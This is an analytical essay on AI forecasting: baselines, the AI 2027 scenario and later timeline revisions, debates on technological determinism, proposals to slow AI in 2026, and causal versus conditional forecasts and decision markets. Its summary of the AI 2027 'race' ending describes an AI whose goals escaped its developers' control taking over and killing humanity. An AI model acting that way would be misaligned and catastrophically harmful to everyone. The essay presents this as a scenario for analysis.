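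Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, drop emissions that high from the next generation of scenarios. They call them implausible, citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Their "Medium" scenario extends current policies and trends, while their "High" one assumes that governments roll policies back. They decline to give either a probability. They also leave out economic damage from climate change, so that other researchers can add it later without counting it twice. They acknowledge that their judgements of plausibility therefore depend on the hypothetical assumption that no such damage occurs.

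The choice of baseline changes how much progress the world appears to have made. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) puts warming by 2100 at about 2.8°C in the Medium scenario. That is 1.7°C less than in RCP8.5, but only 0.7°C less than the average of the published scenarios without additional climate policy. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline therefore more than doubles the apparent progress, whereas the minister in the earlier example halved it. Hausfather and colleagues accept that nobody can know where the world was heading. Even the 0.7°C is hard to divide between policy and technology, because solar power became cheap partly through decades of public research and subsidy.

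### *AI 2027* and its dates

The best-known attempt to write down the likely path of AI is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain is making progress on algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. During 2027, its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. China nationalises its AI research and plans to steal OpenBrain's models.

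The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps developing AI whose goals its developers failed to control, and the AI eventually takes over and kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to systems that people can understand better, and humans keep control. The authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome, and then added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. They describe their goal as "predictive accuracy" and say the scenario is not a recommendation.

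*AI 2027* tries to describe an expected future. Governments act throughout it, so even the race ending does not show what would happen without new policy. Readers also cannot measure the benefit of slowing down by comparing the endings, because the endings also differ in how well the technical work on controlling AI turns out.

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors were confident about 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI, AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 16% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the other 41% spread thinly over later years.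 The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year, and the median is 2030. It is common for the median to be later than the mode in forecasts of this kind, because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but can't arrive before today.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began drafting in January 2024, and had moved to 2028 by the time it published. Lifland's was 2031. Both have since moved their medians later. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the new medians with the old mode, 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved, but by a year less than that comparison suggested.

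| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Assumption about deliberate slowdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) | Unclear |
| January 2026 | AGI | Medians of December 2030 and January 2035 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 | None: progress as fast as is technically feasible |
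| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters think it likely in 2027 | None that is substantial |

The milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly the equivalent for research, in that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

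The last column matters as much as the dates. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed that they did not. It then chose to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible. This is a sensible choice for anyone weighing a slowdown, but the earlier and later forecasts may rest on different assumptions.

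The November revision followed a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the pace of work inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, putting this acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

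Other data point to slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that the length of real tasks AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected. Both findings may be right, since research at Anthropic could be speeding up while AI at OpenAI still struggles with long, messy jobs. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline when it is only a possibility, and he thinks a plan should work under either outcome.

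### Why a detailed story is persuasive

A scenario can have a sound outline and still be very unlikely to happen as written, because every added detail also has to come true. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timing and government involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they had to pick specific goals for the AI, although nobody can predict those well.

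Readers often find a story more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would break off, both in that year. The second group's estimates averaged 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%, even though every future with both events includes a break in relations. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

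*AI 2027* gives reasons of this kind throughout. The danger is that a policymaker will prepare for the scenario's details. The scenario had China consolidating its AI companies by mid-2026, but by August of that year the AI Futures Project saw no sign that this had happened. A policy designed around that consolidation would have been wasted effort, while one that depended only on AI speeding up AI research would still make sense.

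### Whether AI has a business-as-usual future

Some analysts doubt that AI has a default worth describing. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". Even without further technical progress, it argues, wide adoption of existing AI would change work and cultural institutions.

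In the centre's mildest scenario, "Plateau", developers run out of high-quality training data, investors lose interest, and companies take years to fit AI into their work. In one of its two endings, AI shares crash and doctors use AI for diagnosis, but most people have time to adapt, and by 2029 they see AI as just another tool. Most people would call that close to business as usual. The centre introduces its claim more carefully, calling non-disruptive scenarios "unlikely" rather than impossible. Plateau has since become less likely. The centre had progress flattening further by late 2026, but METR found at that time that it was accelerating at Anthropic.

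The centre is probably right that nobody should plan on "business as usual" if that means daily life stays much the same. But however disruptive AI becomes, an analyst can still describe a no-new-policy future by asking what would happen if legislatures passed nothing more. In CBO's baseline, for example, the population ages and debt grows while the law stays the same. Plateau's other ending falls outside such a baseline because the United States, the European Union and China respond to a wave of cyberattacks by banning the open publication of large models.

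### How to state a baseline

A description of a default future should state what is held fixed, for how long, and whose responses are included. For the verification systems discussed earlier, a usable statement would be: "If no government funds a dedicated verification programme before the end of 2029, and everyone else responds to events as they normally would, there is a 10% chance that two rival governments will share a working system by then." The 10% is invented, but it is clear what it refers to. The condition rules out funding for a dedicated programme but leaves other policy free to change, so governments might still negotiate, and chipmakers might build some of the tools for their own reasons.

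The time limit matters because the assumption that policy won't change becomes less plausible each year. Congress might well pass no major AI law in the next six months, but it would be strange to call ten years without one the default if AI came to do most research in that time. A baseline that long can still be useful for comparing policies, as CBO's is, but few people should expect it to come true.

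The November forecast from the AI Futures Project meets part of this standard. It assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown and covers the period to the end of 2027, though people could disagree about what counts as "substantial". To turn it into an expected future, a forecaster also needs to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown, which would certainly delay the arrival past 2027. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 is then 0.7 × 60% = 42%. A company planning its hiring for 2028 should use the 42%, while a government deciding whether to slow development should start from the 60%.

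## Whether competition fixes the path of AI in advance

Giving a slowdown a 30% chance makes sense only if a slowdown could happen. Technological determinists doubt that decisions such as whether to slow down matter much. In their view, physics and competition settle which technologies people develop, and roughly when. If they are right, a forecast of AI could help people prepare for what is coming but not choose a different path.

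Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the strongest recent case for this view. They argue that whatever anyone decides now, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, including AI that can replace human workers entirely. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but cannot keep it from the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works towards automating the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. Drago, who wrote the most detailed reply, *Technocalvinism*, co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep people economically useful. Both sides have a commercial interest in their position, so their motives don't help much in deciding who is right.

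### What the history of invention shows

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call the resulting network a "tech tree" and say that people discover it rather than design it. This is true, but the tree does not fix a single order of invention, because many inventions do not depend on each other. Suppose one line of research leads to five kinds of cyberattack and another to five kinds of defence, and each invention depends only on the one before it in its own line. The ten inventions can then appear in 252 different orders, including one in which all five defences come before any attack. Drago makes the same point with older weapons, noting that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Some real defences do depend on studying the attack, which would reduce the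 number of possible orders, but seldom to one.

Independent discovery is better evidence for determinism. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. If Bell had never lived, the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time. Barnett and colleagues see this pattern in AI too. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

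Allan Dafoe, who wrote his thesis on technological determinism and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described a similar window in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Important ideas about neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to make use of them, so the breakthroughs could not have come much earlier. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so the breakthroughs were unlikely to come much later.

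These cases show that removing one inventor rarely matters. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if governments or investors as a group chose differently. Hall and Héroult lived at the same time, could read much of the same chemistry and worked in similar industrial economies, so their work doesn't amount to two independent runs of history. The examples also include only inventions that somebody made. Drago lists some that people could have had but did without. For instance, the ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

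Drago is less convincing about AI itself. Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. Drago concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer, citing the fact that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020. This shows that experts changed their forecasts, but not how long general AI would have taken without the donations.

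Barnett and colleagues' third piece of evidence is that isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. But Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys and never used them for transport. Drago dismisses the usual explanation, that they had no animals to pull carts, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows. He accepts that wheels would have been more efficient, so the example shows that a society can go without a better technology for a very long time.

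Even the successful cases of convergence are evidence against a fixed timetable. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than 2,000 years before it appeared in Mesoamerica. A policymaker would regard a delay of even 20 years as a large effect, though a determinist can still say that both societies developed writing in the end. Drago complains that determinism is unfalsifiable if every missing technology counts as one that has not arrived yet. The complaint is fair unless determinists say in advance how long they would wait before admitting they were wrong.

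The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks determinism may be true of simple technologies but fails for complex ones. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) argues that the number of possible designs grows so fast that people will never invent most of them. For example, there are about 75 million ways to choose five components from 100, and about 8 trillion ways to choose five from 1,000. Institutions therefore influence which designs people find. But "AI that can replace workers" describes what a system does, and many designs might do it. Nielsen's argument is good evidence that the kind of AI remains open, including how easily people can understand or control it, but weak evidence that nobody will build any AI that replaces workers.

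### When people have held a technology back

People have sometimes declined to use technologies that worked, and Barnett and colleagues offer two explanations. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams produced electricity for nearly the same price. Human cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, and it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage. They argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it gives a quick and overwhelming advantage. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

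Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. The attempt to limit their spread and use has gone better than that suggests. Nielsen points out that the nuclear powers still control the necessary uranium and plutonium fairly well, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. One generation of restraint on cloning is little evidence about the next few centuries, but a 25-year pause in developing the most dangerous AI would be far longer than most people who want a slowdown are asking for.

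AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* offers more systematic evidence. The research group looked for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. By 2023 it had investigated nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering that reflects sunlight to cool the planet.

Resistance to nuclear power began with local opposition and grew into national movements. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives three starting dates: 1964, when plans for a plant at Bodega Bay in California collapsed; 1987, when Italy held a referendum on nuclear power; and 2011, when Germany decided to close its plants. As of October 2023, it listed the resistance as continuing. It estimates the lost value at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives. A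 summary of the same research, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, says the annual cost to a country has sometimes reached tens of billions of dollars, so the estimates are rough.

The restraint on nuclear power lasted partly because it kept the technology expensive. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity lowered the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, public opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Safety oversight also raised construction costs in the United States about tenfold, according to AI Impacts. Nuclear power then stayed uncompetitive in many places, so people could more easily keep doing without it. Limits on using AI might slow its development in the same way, but AI Impacts is very unsure of this, because a laboratory may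 be able to build dangerous systems while deploying very little.

Vaccine trials are a harder case for Barnett and colleagues to explain, because the benefits would have come within months. In a "challenge trial", researchers vaccinate volunteers and then infect them on purpose, instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. In a table, it estimates the loss from not running them at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, although in its summary it more cautiously says many thousands of lives and "billions or trillions of dollars". Nobody ran a challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the ordinary way.

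Ethics boards, which the United States created by law in 1974, do much to keep challenge trials rare. Board members can expect blame if a volunteer dies in a trial they approved. They get little credit if a trial saves lives, and nobody holds them responsible for patients who die waiting for a vaccine. Researchers still ran at least 60 challenge trials around the world between 1970 and 2018, but during the pandemic, a few months of caution lost most of the benefit such trials could have brought.

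Neither case shows a company giving up a large profit. A vaccine maker would not necessarily have earned much more by selling the same doses a month or two earlier, and a power company cannot charge the public for cleaner air. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, and it expects AI developers to capture more of the value they create. The cases therefore suggest that restraint is easiest when the people who decide cannot collect the gains, even if the gains are large and arrive quickly. This differs from the condition Barnett and colleagues propose. AI companies can collect the gains, but a regulator with the power to refuse permission might not be able to.

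AI regulators would face two problems that nuclear regulators did not. First, a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is easy to recognise. Second, if a single AI system could cause a global disaster, stopping nine out of ten would not be enough. With reactors, the danger grows roughly with their number, so preventing most of them prevents most of the danger.

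Restraint can also end abruptly. For more than thirty years, climate scientists treated research on geoengineering as taboo. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

### Why AI might be harder to resist

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI is a technology nobody can refuse. They reason that because machines can in principle do any task, AI that replaces workers would raise output in nearly every industry, and a country without it would soon fall behind. In their example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in each room, while a thousand robots that work alone can clean a thousand rooms. They expect tools that assist workers to do well only until AI is good enough to work without people.

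Drago replies that assistive tools might keep up. There are more individual customers than companies, so the tools' makers could improve them faster and cut their cost, as the makers of solar panels did. Renewable energy is a good precedent for part of this argument, because early subsidies helped it compete with fossil fuels on price. But electricity from a solar panel is as useful as electricity from coal, while a tool that needs a human operator is at a disadvantage once AI no longer benefits from the help. The idea, which Drago admits is speculative, gives a reason to think that public money could change how the transition happens, and a much weaker reason to think that full automation will never come.

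Fisher and Severini question the claim of inevitability in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), which predates the Mechanize essay. They argue that a person who believes human-level AI is on the horizon has to accept that machines can be intelligent, that the long-run patterns of history will continue, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. Calling it inevitable requires certainty about all three. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 73% sure of the conclusion.

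This is a good objection to the word "inevitable", but Barnett and colleagues don't need that word or exponential growth to make their argument. They need only assume that AI able to do any job is feasible and that somebody will profit from building it. The past year's progress has made the first assumption easier to accept. Fisher and Severini also warn that believing in inevitability drives companies and states to race, and this warning doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

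Some critics appeal to human agency, citing people such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that an apparent American missile attack was a false alarm. Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, which is reason enough to reject the idea that individuals never matter, but his decision did not rid the world of nuclear weapons. Others say that humanity could learn to act together and refuse a technology. Perhaps it could, but this only asserts agency unless they explain why rivals would keep to the agreement.

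Dafoe's 2015 account of determinism is more useful because it explains when a society gets to choose. A society can ignore a new technology until a rival adopts it and becomes richer or stronger. It then has to follow or lose resources to that rival. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology merely opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states speeds up adoption, because countries fear attack or coercion by others.

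Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers brought gun-making under central control in the seventeenth century and paid the gunsmiths not to work. Dafoe says the country lost the technology, which is probably too strong, since some Japanese went on using guns for hunting and to protect crops. Japan did fall far behind in weapons, but this did it little harm for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. The sea had protected Japan until Perry came, and a state on the Asian mainland would have faced such a threat much sooner.

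Historians who study single inventions tend to find people making choices, while those who study centuries tend to find constraints. Dafoe thinks both can be right, just as wind causes the ripples in a harbour and the Moon causes its tides. Timescale matters for AI policy too. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one adopts AI and grows by 10% a year while the other refuses it and grows by 2%. After one year the second economy is about 7% smaller than the first. After ten years it is less than half the size. These growth rates are invented, but they show how a country could delay briefly without falling far behind and still be unable to refuse AI for good. A military advantage might matter sooner.

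### Whether, when, in what order and under what rules

Barnett and colleagues concede in passing that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use, and maintain only that nobody can do without it altogether. Yet their essay treats four separate claims as one: that a technology will exist, that it will arrive at a certain time, that it will arrive before or after the safeguards against it, and that people will use it under certain rules.

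A technology can be certain to arrive while its timing and consequences remain open. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI able to replace all workers is bound to come, and will come in 2030 if nobody intervenes. A safeguard against its worst misuse will be ready in 2032, and each year with the AI but without the safeguard carries a 10% risk of disaster, so the risk over the two unprotected years is 19%. Delaying the AI by two years would remove that risk, and so would finishing the safeguard two years sooner. The AI still arrives in either case. The delay would fail, however, if it held up the safeguard too, for instance because researchers needed the new AI to test it.

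Barnett and colleagues treat the timing as open. They want full automation to come sooner, and are hiring people to help, because they expect it to produce medical cures and great wealth. Drago calls this inconsistent, comparing them to Marx, who thought revolution was inevitable but still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The comparison is unfair, because a person can consistently believe something is bound to happen and work to make it happen sooner. But anyone who believes effort can speed up automation has to accept that effort could also delay it. The remaining disagreement is about whether sooner is better, which the supposed laws of technology cannot settle.

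The order of inventions is harder to influence. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car. AI safety research likewise aims to prepare protections before the danger arrives. Dafoe supports that research but gives reasons to doubt how much difference it makes. Somebody has to find two technical paths that would both work, predict where each leads, and choose one that others would not have taken anyway. Human feedback training, which teaches models to give answers that people prefer, came from researchers worried about safety. It also made AI products much more useful, so companies would have needed something like it regardless. Dafoe guesses that without any investment in safety it might have arrived about two years later.

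Nielsen offers a way to tell which safeguards need outside help. Companies pay for safety when customers notice its absence straight away. At airlines, for example, deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Companies do much less about harms that fall on other people or take decades to appear, such as those from air pollution and asbestos. Money for AI safety should therefore change the order of events most where the people in danger are not the developer's customers. A drug company, for instance, could profit from a tool for designing viruses while everyone else bore the risk of a pandemic.

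The rules for using a technology can matter as much as the technology itself. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technological determinist, compares the path to automation with the end of the British Empire. It accepts that Britain was always going to lose its large colonies, because governing them from so far away cost too much. But Canada and Australia gained independence gradually and peacefully, whereas India's came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Few people would say that the route to independence made no difference. The analogy shows that steering AI could still matter even if the destination were certain, though it is not evidence that anyone can steer it.

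### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted tools to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to give up AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

Amodei followed this in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay outlining a law for the leading laboratories. They would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan is about timing, order and rules, all of which Barnett and colleagues' concession leaves open.

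The race models described earlier would predict the other leaders' support if each company preferred a common limit to a race but would not slow down alone. That support also required little of them, because backing a call for a slowdown commits nobody to one, and September's White House accord set no limit on speed.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, usually by keeping out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can pay for testing and evaluators more easily than small ones. But the companies' self-interest does not show that the danger is unreal, since companies in a dangerous race would also gain from a rule that slowed them all. A better test for capture is whether the law would exempt developers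 whose models are far behind the strongest.

Trump has sent mixed signals on AI regulation. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The condition about China is an example of Dafoe's mechanism, because it makes American restraint depend on how far ahead the country believes it is.

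The proposed delay is short compared with those recommended on the basis of some models. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each of four generations of much stronger models would add 8 to 12 months in total at a laboratory. In Gan's model, the coordinated pace took 51 months longer than racing. A shorter delay would also mean giving up less, and would be easier to maintain while a rival was catching up.

Most bills fail for ordinary political reasons, so the plan's slow progress in Washington is not evidence for determinism. A better test would come if the waiting period became law and a Chinese laboratory then caught up with an American one that was waiting out its 90 days. If Congress then waived the rule, competition would have set the limit on restraint, as Perry's ships did for Japan. If the rule held, or if China adopted one like it, there would be more room for restraint than Barnett and colleagues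 suppose.

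## Forecasting what an intervention would change

If competition leaves some room for choice, policymakers still have to find out which choices would change anything. From a forecast of a 20% chance of a major AI-assisted attack on a country's power grid by 2030, for example, they cannot tell whether replacing the grid's oldest control software would make an attack less likely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason decision-makers have made little use of forecasts. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how AI timelines would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. These questions are more useful, but even a correct answer can lead a policymaker to the wrong choice.

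### What an act is worth

To judge an act, a policymaker needs the probability of each outcome with the act and without it, a value for each outcome, and the cost of acting:

value of the act = sum over all outcomes of [(probability with the act − probability without it) × value of the outcome] − cost

If an attack on the grid has a 20% chance of happening and would do $10 billion of damage, $500 million of new software that lowered the chance to 5% would reduce the expected damage by 0.15 × $10 billion = $1.5 billion, a net benefit of $1 billion. With the same 20% forecast, a $20 million publicity campaign that lowered the chance only to 19.9% would reduce the expected damage by $10 million, a net loss of $10 million.

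The probabilities have to add up to 100% with the act and without it, so an act that makes one outcome less likely must make another more likely. Take an invented rule that slows American laboratories:

| Outcome | Without the rule | With the rule | Value | Change × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American model causes a disaster | 10% | 6% | −100 | +4 |
| A rival state takes the lead in AI | 20% | 30% | −30 | −3 |
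| Neither | 70% | 64% | 0 | 0 |

The rule is worth 1 before its cost, but someone who considers only disasters will value it at 4, and someone who considers only the rival will value it at −3. A policymaker who accepts every probability in the table but rates a rival's lead at −50 should oppose the rule, because its total value is then −1.

### How a helpful treaty can look harmful

The probabilities "with the act" are easy to get wrong. Suppose there is a 40% chance that we live in an alarming world, where AI is hard to control and the chance of serious harm without a treaty is 50%, and a 60% chance that we live in a calm world, where the chance of serious harm without a treaty is 10%. A treaty would halve the chance of harm in either world. But governments are more willing to sign one when they are frightened, so they sign in 60% of alarming worlds and only 10% of calm ones.

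| World | Treaty | Share of all cases | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Yes | 24% | 25% |
| Alarming | No | 16% | 50% |
| Calm | Yes | 6% | 5% |
| Calm | No | 54% | 10% |

Governments sign a treaty in 30% of cases. The chance of harm given a treaty is (0.24 × 25% + 0.06 × 5%) / 0.30 = 21%. The chance of harm given no treaty is (0.16 × 50% + 0.54 × 10%) / 0.70 = 19.1%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes the treaty appear to increase the chance of harm, even though it halves it.

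To find the treaty's effect, the analyst has to keep the mix of worlds the same. If governments never signed, the chance of harm would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. If they always signed, it would be 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 5% = 13%. The treaty therefore lowers the chance by 13 percentage points. The conditional forecasts don't show this reduction because alarming worlds make up 80% of the cases with a treaty, compared with 23% of the cases without one.

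A journalist who knows only that governments have signed the treaty should raise the estimated probability of harm from 19.7% to 21%, because the signing is evidence that the world is dangerous, even though it did not make the world dangerous. Statisticians write the journalist's figure as P(harm | treaty) and the figure a government needs as P(harm | do(treaty)), where "do" means that somebody brings the treaty about.

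The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), gives a medical example of the same difference. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

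The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose governments sign treaties mainly when relations are good, so that they sign in 10% of alarming worlds and 60% of calm ones. The chance of harm is then 7% in worlds with a treaty and 34% in worlds without one. The treaty appears to reduce the chance of harm by 27 percentage points, about twice the true reduction of 13.

### Asking about the effect

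One remedy is to make forecasts conditional on what people know when they decide. Forecasters would estimate the probability of harm separately for an alarming world and a calm one. In the alarming world, they would get 25% with a treaty and 50% without it. In the calm world, they would get 5% with a treaty and 10% without it, so the treaty would not appear harmful in either case. This works only if forecasters know everything that influences both the signing and the harm. For example, a government might sign because of secret intelligence about a rival's AI, and its signing would then still be evidence of danger.

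The conditions must also concern facts that people know before the decision. For example, if a treaty works by preventing a race between laboratories, comparing only futures without a race would hide most of its effect.

Forecasters can also answer the causal question directly by estimating how likely harm would be if the treaty came into force whatever the state of the world. But nobody can score that estimate, because if governments sign, we never find out how much harm there would have been otherwise. A forecaster can build up a track record on which treaties governments sign and how much harm follows, but not on how much harm the treaties prevented.

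Partial randomisation avoids both difficulties where it is practical. A regulator with enough staff to inspect half of a country's data centres could choose them at random. Forecasters could then predict the number of security failures at inspected and uninspected sites, and the regulator could check both predictions. The difference between the two groups would be the effect of inspection, because random selection gives both a similar mix of dangerous and safe sites. No state would decide at random whether to sign a treaty, so the method is better suited to settling the details of a policy than to deciding whether to adopt it.

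### Decision markets

Hanson has argued since 1999 that organisations should consult betting markets before making important decisions. Hanson calls this "futarchy" when a government does it. In a simple version, a company's board opens two markets on its future share price. One refunds all bets unless the board dismisses the chief executive, and the other refunds them unless the chief executive stays. If traders expect a higher share price with a dismissal than without one, the board has a reason to go ahead.

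The slides for Hanson's 2002 talk *Conditional Markets* show how ordinary contracts can produce conditional forecasts, using the example of whether moving American troops would lead to war. The same method works for the treaty. A contract that pays $1 if governments sign would trade at 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if they sign and harm follows would trade at 6.3 cents. Dividing 6.3 by 30 gives a 21% chance of harm if governments sign. The matching contracts for no treaty would give 19.1%. Well-informed traders would therefore reproduce the misleading comparison exactly, and a government that followed the market would refuse to sign.

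Hanson listed this problem in his 2002 slides as "decision selection bias". Others have since treated it as a reason to reject the whole scheme. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) used an American presidential election to show how a society governed by such markets could choose wrongly. Dynomight has pressed the objection since 2022, when *Prediction market does not imply causation* compared conditional markets to observational studies, which record what people do without assigning them to do it.

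Dynomight gives the example of a market on nuclear war, conditional on whether President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the risk that American and Russian forces would fight. They would also reason that a president who gave such an order was in an aggressive mood and might take other dangerous steps. The price would reflect both risks, so it would overstate the danger of the no-fly zone itself.

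Dynomight uses two coins to show that the problem can remain even if the market makes the decision and no official's mood matters. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Whichever coin has the higher price gets flipped, its contracts pay $1 for heads, and the other coin's traders get their money back. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise, somebody will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

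*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, turned this into a real market. Under its rules, the nature of coin B would be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. Before then, traders bid B far above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. After the announcement, the prices corrected. Dynomight then described a version that might close without warning on any day, so that the misleading price could last until the decision.

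Dynomight also proved that no payment scheme can fix this while the market refunds bets on the option it rejects. Two traders who disagree only about what would happen in the cases where the market rejects an option will pay the same price, because neither gains or loses anything in those cases. Nobody can then tell from the price which of them is right.

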